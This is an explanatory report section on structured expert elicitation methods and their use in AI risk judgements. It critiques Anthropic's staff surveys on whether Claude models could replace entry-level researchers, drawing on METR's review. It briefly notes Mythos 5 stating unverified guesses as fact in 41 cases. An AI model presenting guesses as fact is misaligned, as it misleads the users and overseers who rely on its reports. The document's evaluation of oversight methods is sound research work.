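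Whether structured elicitation improves accuracy can depend on how well the participants know the subject. In a 1971 experiment by Jolson and Rossow, computing staff and naval personnel became more accurate over the rounds when the questions concerned their own field, and less accurate when they did not. This matters for AI agents because hardly anyone can yet claim expertise in how often they fail in real-world use.

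Fewer studies compare Delphi with meetings. In *Comparing face-to-face meetings, nominal groups, Delphi and prediction markets*, Graefe and Armstrong (2010) leave out two that did not measure accuracy on numerical questions, so three studies favour Delphi and one favours meetings. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur more often than not. In a further study, which Rowe and Wright count for neither side, Delphi did better than meetings on factual questions but worse on forecasts.

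### How large the gain is

Graefe and Armstrong measured how much accuracy an organisation gains from structured elicitation, which counting studies does not show. They randomly assigned 227 students to 44 groups, 11 for each of four methods. Every group estimated ten percentages. One was the share of American adults who had completed four years of college in 2006, given that the share in 1980 was 17%.

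The methods included Delphi, an ordinary meeting, nominal groups and prediction markets. The nominal groups followed essentially the same steps as the IDEA protocol. In the prediction markets, people traded contracts whose final value was the correct answer, so the last price served as the group's estimate.

| Method | Average error (percentage points) | Compared with meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi | 5.62 | 22% smaller |
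| Nominal groups | 5.92 | 18% smaller |
| Prediction markets | 7.07 | 2% smaller |
| Meetings | 7.21 | |

A 22% smaller error would be useful, but with 11 groups per method, none of the overall differences was statistically significant. Delphi did significantly better than meetings on two individual questions and worse on none, while markets did significantly worse than meetings on three and better on none. Markets may do better on other kinds of question. *Prediction Markets versus Alternative Methods* describes a field experiment in which they matched Delphi on long-term forecasts.

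The students' opinions of the methods poorly predicted accuracy. They rated meetings more favourably than Delphi in most respects, although people in meetings had the least confidence in their group's answers.

The experiment probably understates how much structure would help a panel of experts, because the students all knew roughly the same things and none had authority over another. Graefe and Armstrong expect meetings to do worse in groups with a hierarchy and unevenly spread knowledge, but they did not test this.

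### What discussion adds to an average

Graefe and Armstrong also compared each structured group's result with the average of its members' first answers. Delphi was significantly more accurate than that average overall, but on only three of the ten questions individually. Nominal groups were better on three questions and worse on one, and their overall gain could be due to chance. Much of the improvement over a single person therefore seems to come from averaging several people's answers.

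Graefe and Armstrong took the mean of the first answers but the median of the final ones, so some of Delphi's gain may come from the change of rule rather than from feedback.

Answering twice may also help by itself. Rowe and Wright cite two experiments in which some people reconsidered their estimates without feedback, while others first saw feedback from the group. The feedback made no useful difference or did harm. In most such experiments, the feedback was only a mean or a median.

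Showing panellists each other's reasons seems to work better than showing them the group's average. In a 1996 experiment, Rowe and Wright gave some panellists the reasons, some the average, and some neither. Those who saw reasons were the least inclined to change their forecasts but improved the most, because the changes they did make tended to be in the right direction.

It seems to matter less whether experts read each other's reasons or hear them. Of six studies that compared Delphi with nominal groups, two favoured nominal groups, one favoured Delphi, and three found no notable difference. An analyst choosing between Delphi and IDEA can therefore decide on practical grounds, such as whether the experts can all attend a call.

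Training and teamwork can improve forecasts without a full elicitation protocol. The Good Judgment Project competed in the same US intelligence tournament as the researchers who tested IDEA. It randomly assigned volunteers to receive brief training in probability or none, and to work alone or in teams. Both training and teamwork improved accuracy. However, its forecasters worked on world events for months and found out how well they had done, whereas a panel on AI agents may meet once and never learn the answers.

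### Surveys of Anthropic's staff

Anthropic has used a less formal method to judge whether a new Claude model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. Its safety policy required this judgement because such a model might speed up AI research so much that safety measures could not keep pace.

At first, Anthropic could answer the question with benchmarks, because a model that failed the company's research tasks could not do the whole job. By Claude Opus 4.5, in 2025, the models had roughly reached the scores below which Anthropic could easily answer "no", so it also surveyed its staff. The table compares three of these surveys from Anthropic's system cards, the safety reports it publishes with new models.

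| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff asked | 18, mostly from the 30 heaviest users of its coding agent | 16, in a wider range of roles | 18 |
| Question | Could the model completely automate a junior researcher? | With better tools, is it more than 50% likely to be able to replace an entry-level researcher within three months? | Is it a replacement already, or could it become one within three months? |
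| First answers | 0 yes (2 called it nearly a replacement) | 2 already, 3 likely, 11 unlikely | 1 already, 4 gave it a 50% chance |
| Follow-up | None reported | Anthropic contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely" | None |
| Role in the decision | One input beside the benchmarks | Main basis | Secondary to one official's judgement |

The Opus 4.5 survey was the most careful in some respects. Anthropic had each participant spend over two hours trying the model on their own work, and it set a rule for interpreting the answers. The survey would count as evidence that the model had not crossed the threshold if fewer than half the participants said it could replace a junior researcher and the median estimate of its effect on their productivity was below a factor of three. This rule was lax, because the result could still have counted as a "no" if eight of the 18 participants had said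 the model could replace a junior researcher.

Anthropic set no such rule for Opus 4.6, although it says the decision rested "primarily" on the survey. The headline result was that none of the 16 respondents thought the model met the threshold. Anthropic reports that the five people it contacted either had been judging an easier or different threshold or became more pessimistic on reflection. It says the case was weaker than for any earlier model.

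METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) is an outside assessment based partly on unpublished details of this survey. METR found that one of the five did not directly answer the question after the follow-up. An accurate result would have been 15 people below 50% and one without a direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct its risk report.

### The surveys against the protocol steps

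The most serious weakness of the Opus 4.6 survey was its answer scale, whose lowest option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had thought the chance was 40%, the result would still have been 0 of 16. A Delphi or IDEA form would have asked each person for a probability. METR recommends either doing that or adding an option for chances below 1%.

The follow-up gave people who wrongly answered "unlikely" no chance to correct themselves. Checking surprising answers is good practice, and several of the five had contradicted themselves elsewhere in the survey, but checking only the positive answers can make the count too low. Suppose five people think a model is a likely replacement, ten think it is not, and one in five of each group ticks the wrong box. The survey then shows six positive answers, four correct and two mistaken. If the company contacts only those six people,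 it ends up with a count of four, whereas contacting everyone would give the correct figure of five.

METR also worries that staff might feel more pressure to give reassuring answers in a conversation than on a form. It had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone strongly in this case, but it saw only summaries of the exchanges.

The wording may have pushed answers in the same direction. The survey's title referred to the safety level at stake, and staff read at the start that their answers were a main input to the decision. The key question was in a table about capabilities that "we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". Neutral wording would have left out that expectation, which works as an anchor.

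All the participants worked for the company whose product they were judging. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes the AI governance researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who saw a clear potential for groupthink and for professional and social pressure. A structured study with the same people would not remove their shared interest, but the company could add outside experts and report their answers separately.

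The staff may also be poor judges of how much AI helps them. Their estimates of how much Opus 4.6 raised their productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. METR doubts that such answers are calibrated, because the programmers in its own trial misjudged how AI affected their speed.

Anthropic's conclusion may still be right. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the risk report, including its own tests and the lack of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated much of any dangerous field of research.

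### From a survey to one official's judgement

For Mythos Preview, 5 of 18 people gave answers that pointed towards a replacement. Anthropic suspected that this number would fall if it talked to them, as had happened with Opus 4.6, but it didn't do so. It called the results "consistent with" the model not being a replacement. Zvi objected in *Claude Mythos the System Card* that this was the wrong test. A commenter restated the better test as whether the results are inconsistent with the model being a replacement, which they don't seem to be.

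By then Anthropic had changed the threshold, so even a clear yes would not have settled the matter. A model meets the new threshold if it could substitute for all the company's researchers and engineers, or roughly double the pace of AI progress. Anthropic decided that its model did not meet it, relying mainly on a single expert instead of a survey. The expert was the official responsible for the company's safety policy, who made a qualitative judgement drawing on conversations with staff and observation of their work. Anthropic concedes that the basis for this judgement is hard to explain to others.

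Anthropic also published examples of Mythos Preview's mistakes, and it expanded this kind of evidence in its June 2026 card for Claude Mythos 5. It sorted 886 problems from staff sessions with Mythos 5 into groups, including 41 cases in which the model had stated an unverified guess as fact. Outsiders can assess such examples more easily than a count of opinions, although Anthropic used Claude to find and sort them.

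A structured survey would not have taken much more time. Each of the 16 people asked about Opus 4.6 could have given a probability and a reason, read everyone's reasons with the names removed, and answered again. If this took each person an extra hour, it would have added 16 hours of staff time to a decision about the company's most capable model.

### Why nobody knows which is more accurate for agents

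The laboratory experiments compared methods fairly, but they mostly asked students factual questions. The AI studies asked experts relevant questions, but none randomly assigned people to a structured or an informal method. SaferAI's panels used only a structured method and Anthropic's surveys used only an informal one, so neither compared the two.

Comparing the two sets of results would not show whether structured elicitation beats informal judgement, because the groups answered different questions and nobody knows the correct answers. Whether staff could have turned Opus 4.6 into a replacement researcher within three months depends on how hard they would have tried, and nobody counts the attacks that fail because an AI model was no help.

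Forecasts of benchmark scores can be checked against the actual scores, but each published survey used only one elicitation method. If one panel predicts scores better than another, the reason may be its members, its questions or how far ahead it had to forecast, rather than its method.

### A test that researchers could run

Researchers could use unpublished evaluation results to make up for the lack of known answers. Developers and testing institutes regularly have results for new agents weeks before they publish them. They could give researchers a description of each agent and task, withhold the outcome, and let groups estimate it. A typical question would be, "Will this agent solve this task in at least 10 of 20 runs?"

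Researchers would randomly assign people to groups of five, and the groups to one of two methods. The informal groups would meet and agree on a probability however they liked, while the structured groups would follow the IDEA protocol. Both would see the same material and have the same total time, since extra time alone might improve the answers.

Researchers could use the structured groups' first answers to make the remaining comparisons without collecting more data. They could score each person's first answer, the average of the five first answers, and the average of the final ones, which would show how much of the gain comes from averaging and how much from discussion. Members of the informal groups should not write down private answers before they meet, because that step is already part of a structured method.

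Suppose the structured groups' Brier score is better by 0.02. That is about what a perfectly calibrated forecaster gains by being 75% sure instead of 70%. Suppose also that the difference between the two methods' scores varies from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.15. To have an 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% significance level, researchers need about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.15 / 0.02)² ≈ 440

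independent questions, each answered by one group of each kind. If the true gain is 0.04, 110 questions are enough. If it is 0.01, the test needs almost 1,800. Both the 0.02 and the 0.15 are assumptions, so a small pilot should come first.

Questions about agents are rarely independent. If researchers ask ten questions about each agent, and the score differences on those ten have a correlation of 0.2, they need about 1,230 questions instead of the 440 they would need if the questions were independent. Using many agents and benchmarks, with a few questions from each, would be better. The same problem arises if each group answers many questions, because one persuasive member can affect all of the group's answers.

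With 20 questions per group, 440 questions would require 22 groups of each kind, or 220 people. If each question took 12 minutes, each person would work for four hours, and paying them all $200 an hour would cost $176,000. A large developer or a government institute could afford that. Finding 220 people who understand both AI and hacking would be harder, since SaferAI recruited only nine for its ransomware panel. Most participants would probably have to be programmers or security staff with less specialised knowledge.

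The result would apply more directly to questions about what agents can do than to questions about real-world harm. The researchers could include some results from uplift trials, but these are too few to support a separate conclusion.

### A record that others can check

Structured elicitation has some advantages even if it is no more accurate than a meeting. The most important is probably that other people can find its mistakes. METR could identify the survey's answer scale, its leading table heading and the missing reply only because Anthropic gave it the questions and summaries of the follow-up conversations. Readers of the system card had neither, and Anthropic had the right to veto METR's review. A report in the form described earlier would have let anyone do the same checks.

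A record also lets a company learn from its own estimates. If staff had given probabilities for Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview in the same form, Anthropic could compare them across models. As it is, the median estimate of the productivity gain was 100% for both Opus models, but the first survey drew mainly on heavy users and the second did not. The equal medians are therefore weak evidence about whether the newer model helped more.

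The published detail can also mislead. A table of probabilities with ranges looks more scientific than a sentence beginning "our staff think", even if both rest on the same guesses. Participants in the workshop that Jackson and colleagues describe were sceptical of very detailed risk models because, when the data are poor, added detail can create a false sense of accuracy and make the result highly sensitive to assumptions nobody can defend. They saw more promise in combining several weak sources to get at least the right order of magnitude.

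An analyst can reduce this danger by rounding. If experts' answers run from 1% to 30%, the analyst should report a pooled figure of 7.4% as "roughly 5% to 10%, with individual answers from 1% to 30%". Some decisions don't need an exact figure. Jackson and colleagues point out that two risk models can produce very different estimates of annual damage and still rank the possible safeguards in the same order.

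Cost is the other objection. In the earlier example of a small Delphi study, ten experts' time cost $10,000. Stopping after the first answers would have cut that to $6,000 and saved most of the facilitator's work between rounds. The company would still have had separate estimates, written reasons and an average, which seem to provide much of the gain in accuracy. It would have lost the chance to catch misunderstandings, such as that of the expert who counted deleted duplicates and answered 2,000.

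Trained forecasters could reduce the cost further because they are easier to recruit than specialists. Jackson and colleagues report that some forecasters can compete with specialists on certain estimation tasks. But it is not yet known whether they can usefully estimate how much a particular AI capability would help with one step of a cyberattack.
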